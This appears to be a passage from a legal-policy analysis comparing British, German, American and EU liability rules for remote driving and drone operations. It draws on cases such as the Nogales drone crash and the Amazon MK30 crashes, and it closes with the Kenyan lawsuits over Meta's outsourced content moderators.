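The Law Commission's main example is a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection and whose software then fails to bring it to a safe stop. The injured person might have to sue the remote driving company, the network provider and the software developer while each blames the others. In England the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs, so a victim who sues the wrong company can lose most of their compensation. One respondent imagined an unstable signal repeatedly switching control between the driver and the software, which would also keep changing which insurer is liable.

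Under current law, a remote driver must be insured against their own negligence, and their employer is vicariously liable for it. If a hidden defect caused the crash, the driver or employer is normally liable unless they can show that they took all reasonable care. That is difficult to show, so insurers often pay such claims, but this is only a practice, and the insurance brokers' association warned that it might not continue as the technology becomes more complicated.

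In 2022, the Law Commission initially suggested letting victims sue an ERDO for breaching its duties. Respondents objected that a victim would still have to prove, for instance, that the company had not taken reasonable care over its connection, which can fail even when the company is careful. The final proposal copies section 2(1) of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer liable for an accident "caused by an automated vehicle when driving itself". Compensation is unlimited for personal injury and limited to £1.2 million for property damage. Section 3 reduces the payment if the victim was partly at fault. After paying, the insurer can claim from whoever was responsible.

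A victim under this scheme would need to prove that the vehicle caused the accident, but not who or what was controlling it. The insurer would bear the consequences of missing logs, which gives insurers a reason to insist that companies keep them. The pedestrian in the hypothetical Tesla crash in Austin would not have needed presumptions of defect or the rules on joint liability. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, the insurers' body that compensates victims of uninsured drivers, resisted the scheme most strongly. It feared an unlimited bill if hackers or unlicensed companies used remotely driven vehicles without insurance.

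### A defence for the remote driver

Once someone counts as a driver, dozens of offences apply to them, and the Law Commission earlier analysed 81 common ones. A negligent remote assistant commits an offence only under more general laws, such as gross negligence manslaughter in a very serious case. So if two workers in the same control centre are equally careless, the one who was steering may go to court and the one who clicked "proceed" probably will not.

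The Law Commission proposes a defence that would narrow this difference. A remote driver would have a defence unless a competent and careful driver in the same position would have noticed the problem and avoided the offence. The driver would have to work for a licensed organisation, and the regulator would penalise that organisation instead. The Law Commission gives the example of bald tyres or an overloaded vehicle, which a remote driver may be unable to check. A failed sensor or a lost connection raises the same problem. A driver who noticed the picture lagging and kept going would have a much weaker case, because a careful driver would have stopped.

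The defence would probably change less for careless driving than for other offences. Under section 3ZA of the Road Traffic Act 1988, carelessness already depends on the circumstances a driver could be expected to know about, so someone whose screen froze without warning has a good argument against that charge. The defence would matter more for offences that don't require carelessness, such as speeding when the workstation shows the wrong speed.

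The defence has two weaknesses. First, the employer would hold the evidence of what the driver could see, and would risk a penalty if the defence succeeded, so independent access to the records would be essential. Second, the defence excludes drivers whose employers have no licence, and these drivers are likely to have the worst equipment. The exclusion is presumably meant to discourage people from working for such companies, but a new recruit may not know whether the employer has a licence.

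### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Parliament has since passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which follows a joint report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission. The Act is about vehicles that drive themselves. Under section 1, a vehicle is not travelling autonomously if a person is controlling it, or is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.

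The Act divides corporate responsibility between two bodies, which may be the same company. Section 6 requires each authorised vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the developer, with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle keeps meeting the legal standard for driving itself safely and lawfully. Section 12 provides for licensed operators to oversee journeys with no "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is in a position to take over. The operator has to detect and deal with problems during the journey, which can involve remote assistance. Sections 24 and 25 make it an offence for these companies to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone then dies or is seriously injured. If Cruise had been operating in Britain under the Act, it could have faced charges under these sections.

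Section 47 protects a user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. A remote worker cannot claim that immunity because a user-in-charge must be inside the vehicle. A remote assistant has little need of it, but a remote driver would benefit from similar protection. The Act does not include the Law Commission's defence or create ERDO licences. Most of the Act does not apply to a car driven remotely, because that car has a driver.

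Little of the Act is in force. Shakespeare Martineau's *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that almost all its provisions need secondary legislation. The government asked the public 125 questions about the details in December 2025. According to another firm's briefing, Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), the government had not published its response by 28 July 2026. Most of Part 5 had come into force on 15 May, allowing the government to grant permits for taxi-like and bus-like services in automated vehicles. Applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later, and the government expected the first passenger services by the end of the year. But operator licensing had not started, and there is no sign that it has since.

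The government also consulted until 9 September on the safety principles for authorising vehicles. From 7 January 2027, companies may use words such as "driverless" and "self-driving" in marketing to British users only if the government has listed or authorised the vehicle. A company that delivers ordinary cars by remote driving will not be able to call them driverless.

The remote driving advice has had less success. In 2023 the transport minister, Jesse Norman, said his department would "carefully" consider it, according to TechInformed's *Remote driving tech will need robust regulation warns UK Law Commission*. In August 2026 the Law Commission's project page, *Remote driving*, still gave the status as advice published. As a stopgap that needed no Act of Parliament, the Law Commission had also suggested banning remote driving without a safety driver in the vehicle unless the company had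 a special order. The government does not appear to have adopted that either. Remote driving companies in Britain therefore still work under the 1986 regulations.

### Germany's technical supervision

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG) in 2021 to allow vehicles with an "autonomous driving function" in approved areas. The amendments took effect on 28 July 2021, and the ordinance with the technical detail took effect on 1 July 2022, according to the draft of Germany's later remote driving rules, the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2024).

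These vehicles have no driver, but each must have "technical supervision", which section 1d(3) defines as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve driving manoeuvres for it. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. Under section 1e(2), if the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it puts itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends data for judging them. Under section 1f(2), the supervisor may approve a manoeuvre only if the data allow an assessment of the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic. If a manoeuvre from the supervisor would endanger people, the vehicle must reject it and stay safe by itself.

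The German supervisor has a duty written into law, whereas American courts do not yet seem to have decided whether a remote assistant owes a duty to other road users. Being asked to approve a specific manoeuvre also makes the consequences of the answer clearer than Waymo's question in Austin, which was only whether there was a school bus with active signals. But a supervisor with a poor view of the scene could still approve passing the bus, and the vehicle might not catch the mistake, as happened in Austin.

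Section 1g requires the keeper to store 13 types of data, including the vehicle's position and speed, the delay on the connection, and the commands the vehicle receives from outside. The keeper must store data whenever the technical supervision intervenes, and also when there is an accident, near miss or malfunction. Approvals are recorded even if no accident follows, so a regulator could compare how supervisors answered many similar requests.

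### The German remote driving ordinance

The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) covers cars, buses and lorries that a person drives from outside the vehicle. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. It does not change the rules on autonomous driving, so a company that wants to use both technical supervision and remote driving must satisfy both sets of rules. The German company Vay had already been testing cars without a safety driver in part of Hamburg, under an exemption granted in December 2022. The ordinance allows such exemptions until the end of 2026.

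| | Technical supervisor | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Approves manoeuvres and can deactivate the vehicle | Drives the vehicle in real time |
| Vehicles at once | No fixed limit in the Act | One |
| Legally a driver | No | Yes, under § 3(2) of the ordinance |
| Personal liability to a victim | Victim proves fault, under § 823 of the Civil Code | Fault presumed, under § 18 StVG |
| Keeper's liability for injuries | Without fault, up to €10 million per accident | Without fault, up to €5 million per accident |
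| Insurance must include this person | Yes, under § 1 of the Compulsory Insurance Act | Yes, under § 16(2) of the ordinance |

The keeper (*Halter*) is the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense and decides how to use it. Section 7 StVG makes the keeper strictly liable when the operation of a vehicle kills or injures someone, except in cases of force majeure. According to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, the company that operates the remote driving system counts as the keeper. Section 8 exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, unless they are driving autonomously. A slow delivery vehicle could therefore be exempt from strict liability while a person drives it remotely, but not while it drives itself.

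The lower limit for remote driving would matter only in a catastrophic accident. It also applies only to liability without fault, so a victim who proves negligence can claim more.

Two of the ordinance's conditions remove problems that victims might face in the United States. Section 10(1) requires the remote driver to be an employee of the keeper, so the company cannot use a contractor's staff and then dispute whose workers they were. The workstation and driver must also be in Germany. The driver must be at least 21, have held a licence for three years, and pass a breath test before each shift. Software at the workstation checks that the driver is present and paying attention.

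The ordinance deals with delay by limiting speed. The total time for pictures to reach the driver and commands to return to the vehicle may not normally exceed 0.2 seconds. If it does, the workstation must calculate a lower speed at which the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it would have done in 0.2 seconds at its original speed. At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the limit falls to 40 km/h. For the earlier car travelling at 9 mph with a half-second delay, it would fall to about 3.6 mph. If the delay continues, the workstation repeats the calculation from the reduced speed, so the 40 km/h limit would fall to 32 km/h and then further.

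The German rule also requires the vehicle to recognise a lost connection and reach a minimal risk condition by itself without endangering other road users. It may do this with less automation than a car needs to drive itself. In Britain the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, had argued that any adequate fallback would in effect be an automated driving system. Meeting the German requirement with simpler equipment would be hardest at a busy junction.

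Section 15 and Annex 3 require the keeper to record the driver's identity, the commands to the vehicle, the connection delay, and the vehicle's speed and acceleration. For crashes, near misses and broken connections, the record covers the ten seconds before and after the event, and the keeper must send it to the Federal Motor Transport Authority immediately. An injured person can demand the data needed for a claim. The record includes most of the control log that would have settled who was driving in Tesla's crashes, but not the video that the driver saw. Because the vehicle stores the data, a command lost on the way to it might leave no trace.

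### A cyclist hit when the connection drops

Suppose a remote driver is delivering an empty hire car and turns across a cycle lane at 20 km/h. The connection drops halfway through the turn. The car detects the loss after 0.3 seconds, then brakes while holding its steering angle, and travels about four metres before it stops. It hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. At first nobody knows whether the driver had checked the cycle lane.

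In Britain today, the cyclist would claim against the driver and the employer. If the driver had not checked the lane, the vehicle's insurer would pay, as after any careless turn. If the driver had checked and the cyclist arrived just as the connection failed, she would need to blame the company's system. She could argue that the emergency stop is badly designed because it lets the car keep turning blindly through a cycle lane. This is a good argument, but she might need experts to make it, and the company could blame the network or its software supplier. The insurer might settle anyway. The 2018 Act would not help her, because an ordinary hire car with an automatic stop is not a self-driving vehicle. Under the Law Commission's plan, the insurer would pay her whatever the cause.

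British prosecutors could consider charging the driver with careless driving or, if the fracture was serious enough, with causing serious injury by careless driving under section 2C of the Road Traffic Act. They would have to prove that the driver fell below the standard of a competent and careful driver before the connection dropped. The company would face, at most, the minor vehicle offences or a rare prosecution under workplace safety law. If the Law Commission's plan were in force, the driver could also use the new defence, and the regulator could fine the company or suspend its licence. If the company knew its connection often dropped at that junction but left this out of its safety case, it could face prosecution as well.

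In Britain, the company's insurer would probably bear the final cost, and the company would pay higher premiums. The insurer could seek a contribution from the software supplier if the emergency stop was defective. Recovering from the network provider would be harder, because mobile contracts usually limit liability for interruptions. The House of Lords held in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957) that an employer can recover from a careless employee, but British insurers later agreed not to pursue such claims without evidence of collusion or wilful misconduct.

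In Germany, the cyclist could claim directly from the keeper's insurer under section 115 of the Insurance Contract Act. The keeper is liable under section 7 StVG even if its staff and equipment were faultless. A dropped connection is an ordinary risk of remote driving, so it would almost certainly not count as force majeure. It is less clear whether a sophisticated cyberattack would. If the cyclist had ridden carelessly, her compensation would be lower.

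The cyclist could also claim against the remote driver, who would have to disprove fault under section 18. The driver might object that nobody can be driving a car that no longer receives commands. Section 3(2) of the ordinance seems to address this objection, since it treats a person as the driver for as long as they control the vehicle or are required to ("oder ausführen muss"). A better defence would be the record of the connection, together with evidence that the driver had looked. Even if that defence succeeded, the keeper's insurer would still pay the cyclist.

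German prosecutors could charge the driver with negligently causing bodily harm under section 229 of the Criminal Code, but they would have to prove negligence, because the presumption of fault does not apply in criminal law. A turning driver must give way to cyclists going straight on, so prosecutors would want to know whether the cyclist was visible before the connection dropped. The missing video would make it harder for both sides to argue their case. A German company cannot commit a crime, but its managers can, and the company may have to pay a regulatory fine if they neglected their duties. The Federal Motor Transport Authority must also withdraw the vehicle's permit if the vehicle no longer meets the technical requirements, and a car that hits a cyclist while stopping by itself may well not meet them.

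The German insurer would normally bear the cost in the end, unless it could recover from the maker of the remote driving equipment. The same policy covers the driver, who would usually owe nothing. For any loss the insurance did not cover, German labour courts limit what an employer can reclaim from an employee. The employee generally pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and most or all of the loss for gross negligence.

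## Drone crashes and drone law

German rules on remote driving allow for connections that drop by accident. In April 2006, the crew of a government drone near Nogales, Arizona, cut the connection on purpose because they expected the automation to keep the aircraft safe. The automation could not prevent a crash because the pilot had unknowingly shut off the engine's fuel minutes earlier. This was the first unmanned aircraft accident the NTSB investigated, and it happened while American regulators were still working out who should be responsible for a flight with nobody on board.

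### The crash near Nogales

The aircraft was a Predator B with a 66-foot wingspan that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned and used to watch the southern border. The manufacturer, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, flew and maintained it under contract. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reconstructs the flight from interviews and recorded telemetry.

The pilot, a General Atomics employee, sat in a ground control station at an Army airfield. A Border Patrol agent beside him worked the camera from an almost identical console. Either console could fly the aircraft, and the function of one lever depended on which console was in control.

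| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, stopping the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Feathers the propeller (turns its blades edge-on to the wind) | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, so a pilot who transferred control to that console without first moving the lever would stop the engine. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers before switching and to have a pilot in each seat.

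At about 3:30 a.m. the pilot's screen went blank, then came back frozen. He told the agent he needed the other seat, and the agent left. The pilot switched control without using the checklist, and later said he had been in a hurry. Four seconds after the switch, the display in front of him showed an engine-out warning. He noticed the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The same alarm tone sounded for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had failed.

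The pilot and the technician then shut down the ground transmitter. When a Predator B loses its link, its software is supposed to make it climb to a set altitude and follow a programmed route until somebody reconnects. The aircraft started on the route, but with no engine it could only glide. To save its battery, it switched off the satellite link and the transponder, which tells air traffic controllers an aircraft's identity and height. The automatic restart system depended on the satellite link, and the software could not reopen the fuel valve on its own. Once the aircraft had sunk below the ground antenna's line of sight, nobody could reach it. It hit the ground about 17 minutes after the switch, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

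The second console was working throughout. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to CBP, the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised what was wrong. Cutting the link was a reasonable response to a frozen console, but it left the aircraft under the control of software that could not restart the engine.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, reports that air traffic controllers assumed the drone would fly home by itself, as it had before. CBP had changed the programmed route without telling them, and for nearly three hours they did not know where the aircraft was. The control centre did not file an accident report. Its manager thought a crash could not count as an aircraft accident if nobody had boarded the aircraft, which was consistent with the official definitions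 at the time.

### How the NTSB divided its findings

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor whose presence CBP had required. It listed the repeated console failures, the manufacturer's maintenance and CBP's weak oversight as contributing factors, and made 22 recommendations.

| Party | Main findings | Recommendations |
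|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Skipped the checklist; did not give controllers the required information | None directly; CBP to improve emergency training |
| General Atomics | Gave one lever two functions; restarted frozen consoles without finding the cause | None directly; CBP to require design changes |
| CBP | Let an unready pilot fly; had no engineers able to check the contractor's work | 17, including a backup pilot, a maintenance programme and safer lost-link routes |
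| FAA | Had little authority over government flights; its controllers did not know the drone's route | 5, including recorded conversations, emergency procedures for drones and incident reports from all operators |

The pilot made a mistake although the checklist was within reach. But he had flown a Predator B for only 27 hours. Most of his drone experience was on the Predator A, which has no such lever, and he had not completed the training modules on handovers. A CBP trainee had approved him verbally, on condition that an instructor was in the room. On the night of the crash, the instructor was in a building across the tarmac, and the pilot called him on a mobile phone.

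One log also showed nine console lockups in three months, two of them on the day of take-off. After the last one, the technician swapped circuit cards between the two consoles, which may have moved the fault to the backup. In 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft flown by the US Coast Guard had stopped after the same kind of switch, but the crew restarted it. In August 2006, just over three months after Nogales, a contractor's pilot in Nevada stopped a Predator's engine by pressing the wrong switch while raising the landing gear, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*. The Air Force attributed that crash to pilot error.

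When the NTSB (2007) announced its findings, its chairman, Mark Rosenker, said of people at remote consoles that "the pilot is still the pilot". He also asked why anyone had put up with lockups that would never be tolerated in a cockpit. The first remark alone would have put this pilot in Elish's moral crumple zone. The recommendations did not, because most were addressed to CBP and they covered the pilot's poor training and a console that could stop an engine without his noticing.

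### If the drone had hit the house

The NTSB's division of findings would not have determined whom the family in that house could sue. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence but excludes independent contractors, and the pilot worked for General Atomics. The Act does not allow strict liability either, as the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from a military sonic boom. The family could have argued that CBP's own staff were careless in approving the pilot, but the Act also bars claims over many discretionary decisions by officials.

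General Atomics would have been the easier defendant, since it was vicariously liable for the pilot. Against a claim over the console's design, it might have used the defence the Supreme Court recognised in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which protects contractors that build equipment to government-approved specifications. So the agency that received 17 of the 22 recommendations would probably have been the hardest party to hold liable.

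### The remote pilot in command

Aviation law makes one person on each aircraft, the pilot in command, directly responsible for the flight and gives that person the final say over it. A 2007 FAA notice in the Federal Register applied the same idea to drones, describing the pilot in command as "simply the person in control of, and responsible for" the system.

Since August 2016, Part 107, the American rule for drones under 55 pounds, has required every flight to have a remote pilot in command. The pilot must be able to direct the drone, must keep it in sight, and must make sure that it poses no undue hazard if control is lost "for any reason". Without a waiver, the pilot may fly only one drone at a time. Pilots take a written exam, which the FAA chose over a flying test because, according to its *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025), drones varied too much for a uniform test and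 there were not enough examiners.

This duty is strict, but it comes with authority. A pilot who thinks the wind is too strong can refuse to launch, and the law supports that decision even if the employer wants to go ahead. Remote assistants for robotaxis have no comparable authority. Waymo's adviser in Michigan could answer the question on the screen but could not decide whether the car should be near a school bus.

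The European Union spreads the duties more widely. Under Regulation 2019/947, the operator, usually a company, must write procedures, train staff, assign a remote pilot to each flight and, for riskier flights, get authorisation based on a risk assessment. The remote pilot must be fit to fly, keep within the authorised limits and end a flight that endangers people. Most of the manufacturer's duties come from the companion Regulation 2019/945, which sets technical standards for drones on sale.

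EU law counts someone as the remote pilot of an automatic flight if that person monitors the drone's course and can change it at any time. If nobody can intervene, the operation is autonomous, and if it needs authorisation, the operator must allocate the pilot's tasks in some other way. Someone therefore always answers to the regulator, but a victim's compensation still depends largely on national law. The EU rules also exempt customs and border patrols, so they would not have covered an aircraft like the one at Nogales.

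### One person, many drones

The pilot-in-command model depends on the pilot being able to pay attention. If one person oversees 24 delivery drones and checks each in turn for five seconds, every drone flies unwatched for almost two minutes at a time. The software plans the routes, keeps the drones apart and raises the alarms. The company decides how many drones each person handles, what counts as an alarm and how much rain is too much to fly in.

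One person supervising 24 drone flights could formally be held directly responsible for all of them, and would be under a waiver from Part 107. But this puts the heaviest legal duty on the person with the least influence over any one flight. Hiring 24 pilots would solve the problem, but the cost would end most drone delivery. The other option is to move the duty to whoever decides how many flights each person supervises.

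### Part 108

On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drone flights beyond visual line of sight. The law firm DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls it a "corporate responsibility model". According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds including their load and would fly no higher than 400 feet. Companies would need a permit for lower-risk work and a certificate for larger or riskier operations. The certificate would bring closer FAA supervision and a formal safety management system.

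The proposal would replace the pilot in command with two jobs. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, compliance and training. Flight coordinators would oversee flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the burden of complying falls on the company instead. The FAA would decide case by case whether a company could fly several drones at once.

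The FAA could not take away a flight coordinator's licence after a crash, because coordinators would not have one, and it would look first at the company's permit. Civil liability would change less. A victim could still sue a careless coordinator, and the employer would still be vicariously liable. The victim could also cite the company's breach of a federal rule as evidence of negligence.

The worker might also lose the final say over whether a drone takes off. The FAA's summary gives flight coordinators a duty to intervene but does not mention this authority. A pilot in command who objects to flying in bad weather can cite a regulation, whereas a coordinator would have to persuade a supervisor. If the final rule leaves this authority out, it would be worth adding a right to refuse a flight and protection for anyone who uses it.

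The rule would require better record-keeping than American law requires of robotaxis. Companies would record each flight's path and the names of the staff assigned to it. They would report to the FAA any loss of control or communication, even when nothing was hit, and any flight that caused more than $500 in damage. The FAA would therefore learn of many warning signs that regulators miss when companies report only crashes. The NTSB had asked the FAA to require incident reports from all drone operators after the Nogales crash, nearly two decades earlier.

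The most disputed provisions of the proposed Part 108 rule would shift some responsibility onto other pilots. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that aircraft with people on board would in some circumstances have to give way to drones if the aircraft did not broadcast their position, with exceptions such as near airports. A helicopter pilot without the equipment who collided with a delivery drone might therefore have broken the rule, and the drone company would argue this in court. Yet a small drone is very hard to see from a moving cockpit, so the duty would be difficult to obey. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026.

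Part 108 is not yet law. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, and it was still under review on 3 December, according to Ryan. Congress set a deadline of 7 December. The final text may differ from the proposal. Until the rule takes effect, companies that fly drones out of sight rely on waivers and exemptions from rules built around a pilot.

### Strict liability for damage on the ground

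None of these rules covers who pays when a drone falls through a roof, but Britain had a law on damage caused by aircraft long before drones were common. Under section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982, the owner must pay for loss or damage that an aircraft in flight, or something falling from it, causes to people or property on the ground. The victim does not have to prove negligence. The owner can recover the money from anyone else who was legally at fault. If the owner has hired the aircraft out for more than 14 days without a crew, the hirer takes the owner's place.

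A drone is an aircraft in English law, so the section should apply to delivery drones as it does to airliners. Read literally, it excludes victims whose own negligence contributed to the damage, and they would have to bring an ordinary claim. This exception would rarely affect someone sitting in a garden.

The justification for the rule is that people on the ground get nothing from the flight, cannot avoid it and have no access to the evidence. American victims usually lack this protection. Many states adopted strict liability for ground damage in the 1920s, when people still thought flying exceptionally dangerous, and most later dropped it in favour of negligence. A few, including New Jersey, have kept it. In the other states, someone whose roof is hit by a drone has to show that the operator was careless or the drone defective, though *res ipsa loquitur* should help, since drones do not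 normally hit houses when operated carefully.

### Two Amazon drones that switched off their motors

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, injuring nobody. According to the NTSB's investigation records, both were flying in rain at around 200 feet when their lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, falsely indicated that they had landed, and the software shut off the motors. A recent software change had made the lidar more prone to false readings in rain. The MK30 also lacked the physical switches that Amazon's previous model had underneath to confirm contact with the ground.

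A fall from 200 feet takes about three and a half seconds. No remote pilot could have recognised the fault and restarted the motors in that time, just as Cruise's remote staff could not have stopped the car in San Francisco. The MK30 weighs around 80 pounds, too much for Part 107, so Amazon flies it under airline-type rules with exemptions. Even with the exemptions, each flight has a pilot in command, who would be formally responsible for a fall caused by a software change.

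The model fits the second crash better than the first. After one drone crashed in the rain, it made sense to keep identical drones out of the same rain, or land them, until someone knew the cause. A person with authority over the fleet could have ordered that in a few seconds, without a diagnosis. Whether anyone at Pendleton was careless depends on when they learned of the first crash and whether the second drone was already in the air.

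The same problem may arise outside a test range. In October 2025 two MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one after the other. Drones that share software tend to make the same mistakes, so the person best placed to prevent the second accident is often whoever can ground the whole fleet. Part 107 does not assign that power to anyone, because it treats each flight separately. The EU rules and the proposed Part 108 rightly put the duty on the operator.

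Suppose one of the Pendleton drones had fallen on a greenhouse during a delivery. In England, Amazon as the drone's owner would pay under section 76, and the lidar would matter only if Amazon wanted to recover the money from a supplier. In an EU country, the greenhouse's owner could rely on any national rule on aircraft damage. If the drone had gone on the market after 9 December 2026, the new product liability directive would help with a claim for injury or damage to a private person's greenhouse, but not a commercial grower's. In most American states, the greenhouse's owner would have to sue Amazon for negligence or a defective design. The missing switches and the change that made the sensor vulnerable would be good evidence, but the greenhouse's owner would need an investigation or a court order to learn of them, which few people would pay for over a broken greenhouse.

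### What carries over to roads and robots

Licensing individual pilots is a poor model for remote assistants. An exam can test whether someone knows the airspace rules, but it would not have shown that Waymo's adviser was about to misread a school bus. Individual licensing suits remote drivers better, because they do much the same job as ordinary drivers, and California and Germany already treat them that way. For everyone else, the direction of Part 108 makes more sense, with the company holding the licence and naming the staff on duty, much as the Law Commission wants for remote driving in Britain. In both fields, a company licence protects the public only if the regulator is willing to suspend it.

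Much of aviation's safety comes from keeping aircraft apart, which cannot be done with road traffic. The Nogales drone flew in reserved airspace between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, which other pilots could enter only after contacting controllers. Cars share streets with pedestrians, who carry no transponders and don't report to a controller. Part 108's rule that drones yield to aircraft broadcasting their position has no safe equivalent for pedestrians, because a child without a device must not have less protection than one with a phone.

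Cars have an advantage over drones because they can usually stop, but a car that stops on railway tracks has failed badly, and Cruise's car did its worst damage while carrying out its fallback. One lesson from Nogales therefore applies to cars too. A company should tell the people who will have to deal with its machine what the machine will do when it loses contact or crashes, and tell them again whenever it changes the software. The controllers tracking the Nogales drone expected it to follow an outdated route. Firefighters approaching a robotaxi are in the same position if an update has changed how it responds to a collision. Similarly, a home robot's maker should tell the household whether the robot freezes, sits down or carries on when the connection fails. A two-legged robot that cuts its motors may fall on someone.

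Strict liability for ground damage transfers most easily to pavement delivery robots. A pedestrian knocked over by one is in much the same position as somebody under a flight path, since neither takes part in the business or can see its records. German law already makes the keepers of most road vehicles strictly liable, though a slow delivery robot may be exempt while a person drives it remotely. Home robots are a harder case, because the injured person may be the owner who chose to have the robot there. The case for strict liability is stronger when the injured person is a visitor or a child.

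Aviation's system of accident investigation would be the most valuable thing to copy. The NTSB looks for causes across every organisation involved, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages, though courts may admit its investigators' factual findings. Companies and workers can therefore speak to it with less fear that its conclusions will be used against them in court. At Nogales, this approach produced a much fuller account than one limited to the pilot's mistake. However, victims cannot show a jury the Board's conclusion about the cause and must prove it again.

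The NTSB can do this because there are few air crashes. It investigates only a small selection of road accidents, and no comparable body routinely investigates injuries from delivery or home robots. Whether a crash is investigated also depends on legal definitions. In 2010 the NTSB extended its definition of an accident to cover drone crashes, which had been excluded because nobody was aboard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who would investigate incidents involving automated vehicles without assigning blame or liability. Their remit might not cover a remotely driven car unless it also had automated features that the Act covers. That would exclude some of the accidents that most need an impartial account of who was in control.

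## Content moderators and the liability of the firms behind contractors

The drone pilot at Nogales worked for a contractor, which would have made it hard to sue the government agency that owned the drone. A company that uses a contractor's remote workers for its robotaxis or home robots may expect similar protection. No court seems to have decided yet whether such a company is protected, and the closest cases concern social media.

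Platforms such as Facebook combine software and people much as robotaxi services do. The software scans posts, acts on some by itself and sends others to content moderators, who decide whether the posts break the platform's rules. The software then carries out their decisions. Many moderators work for outsourcing firms, and some have sued Meta, which owns Facebook, because the work made them ill or they lost their jobs. Judges have therefore had to consider whether a company is legally responsible for work that it directs but another firm staffs.

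### The claims in Nairobi

*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Daniel Motaung came from South Africa to work there. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* page on his lawsuit, he says he earned about $2.20 an hour reviewing posts that included beheadings and child abuse, and that the job adverts had not warned him. In 2022 he sued Sama and Meta for himself and the other moderators, alleging human trafficking, unfair labour practices and poor mental health support. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate".

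In January 2023 Sama told its moderators that it was giving up content moderation to concentrate on labelling images for computer vision. About 260 people stood to lose their jobs. Forty-three of them sued in March, and more than 130 others joined later. They said the redundancies were retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit, and that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

*Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), from Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court, sets out the evidence of one claimant, Mahlet Yilma Lemma. She says she applied from Ethiopia to be a call-centre agent and learned what the job involved during training in Nairobi. Moderators had to decide each "ticket", a post or video awaiting review, in an average of 60 seconds or less, and to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each video. Lemma says she had to handle between 500 and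 1,000 items a day. At 1,000 items, an eight-hour day allows less than 29 seconds for each, which is not enough to watch the required 30 seconds of a long video.

### Who was the employer?

Meta argued that Sama had recruited the moderators, signed their contracts and accepted that it was their employer. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya disagreed. He relied on an English case, *Cable & Wireless v Muscat* (2006), under which an employment contract requires an obligation to provide paid work, an obligation to do it, and control over the worker. The wages can come through another firm.

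Judge Ongaya found that Meta supplied the work through its own review system, SRT. The system issued the tickets, timed the moderators' work and bathroom breaks, and scored their accuracy. Sama's managers copied the results onto the moderators' payslips, and the results affected their pay. Sama recruited and trained the moderators and provided the office. Ongaya concluded that Meta was the principal employer and Sama its agent.

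He also held that Meta had duties under Kenya's workplace safety law as the owner of the "digital workspace". This second route could be more useful for remote work because it depends less on the employment contract. A company that controls the screen through which harm reaches a worker would have to make that screen reasonably safe, even if another firm pays the worker.

Ongaya's reasoning relied partly on the fact that nobody had given the court the contract between Meta and its outsourcing firms, so he could not see which duties Sama had taken on. In an earlier Kenyan case, *Opige v Bollore Africa Logistics* (2022), the companies produced their outsourcing agreement, and the court found that the contractor was the sole employer. A platform might therefore have done better by disclosing its contract, unless the contract showed that the platform closely controlled the work.

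### Two appeal judgments on one day

On 20 September 2024, in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal set aside Ongaya's interim ruling, which was supposed only to protect the parties until trial. The judges held that he had gone much too far by deciding who the employer was before anyone had cross-examined a witness, but they did not say that his answer was wrong.

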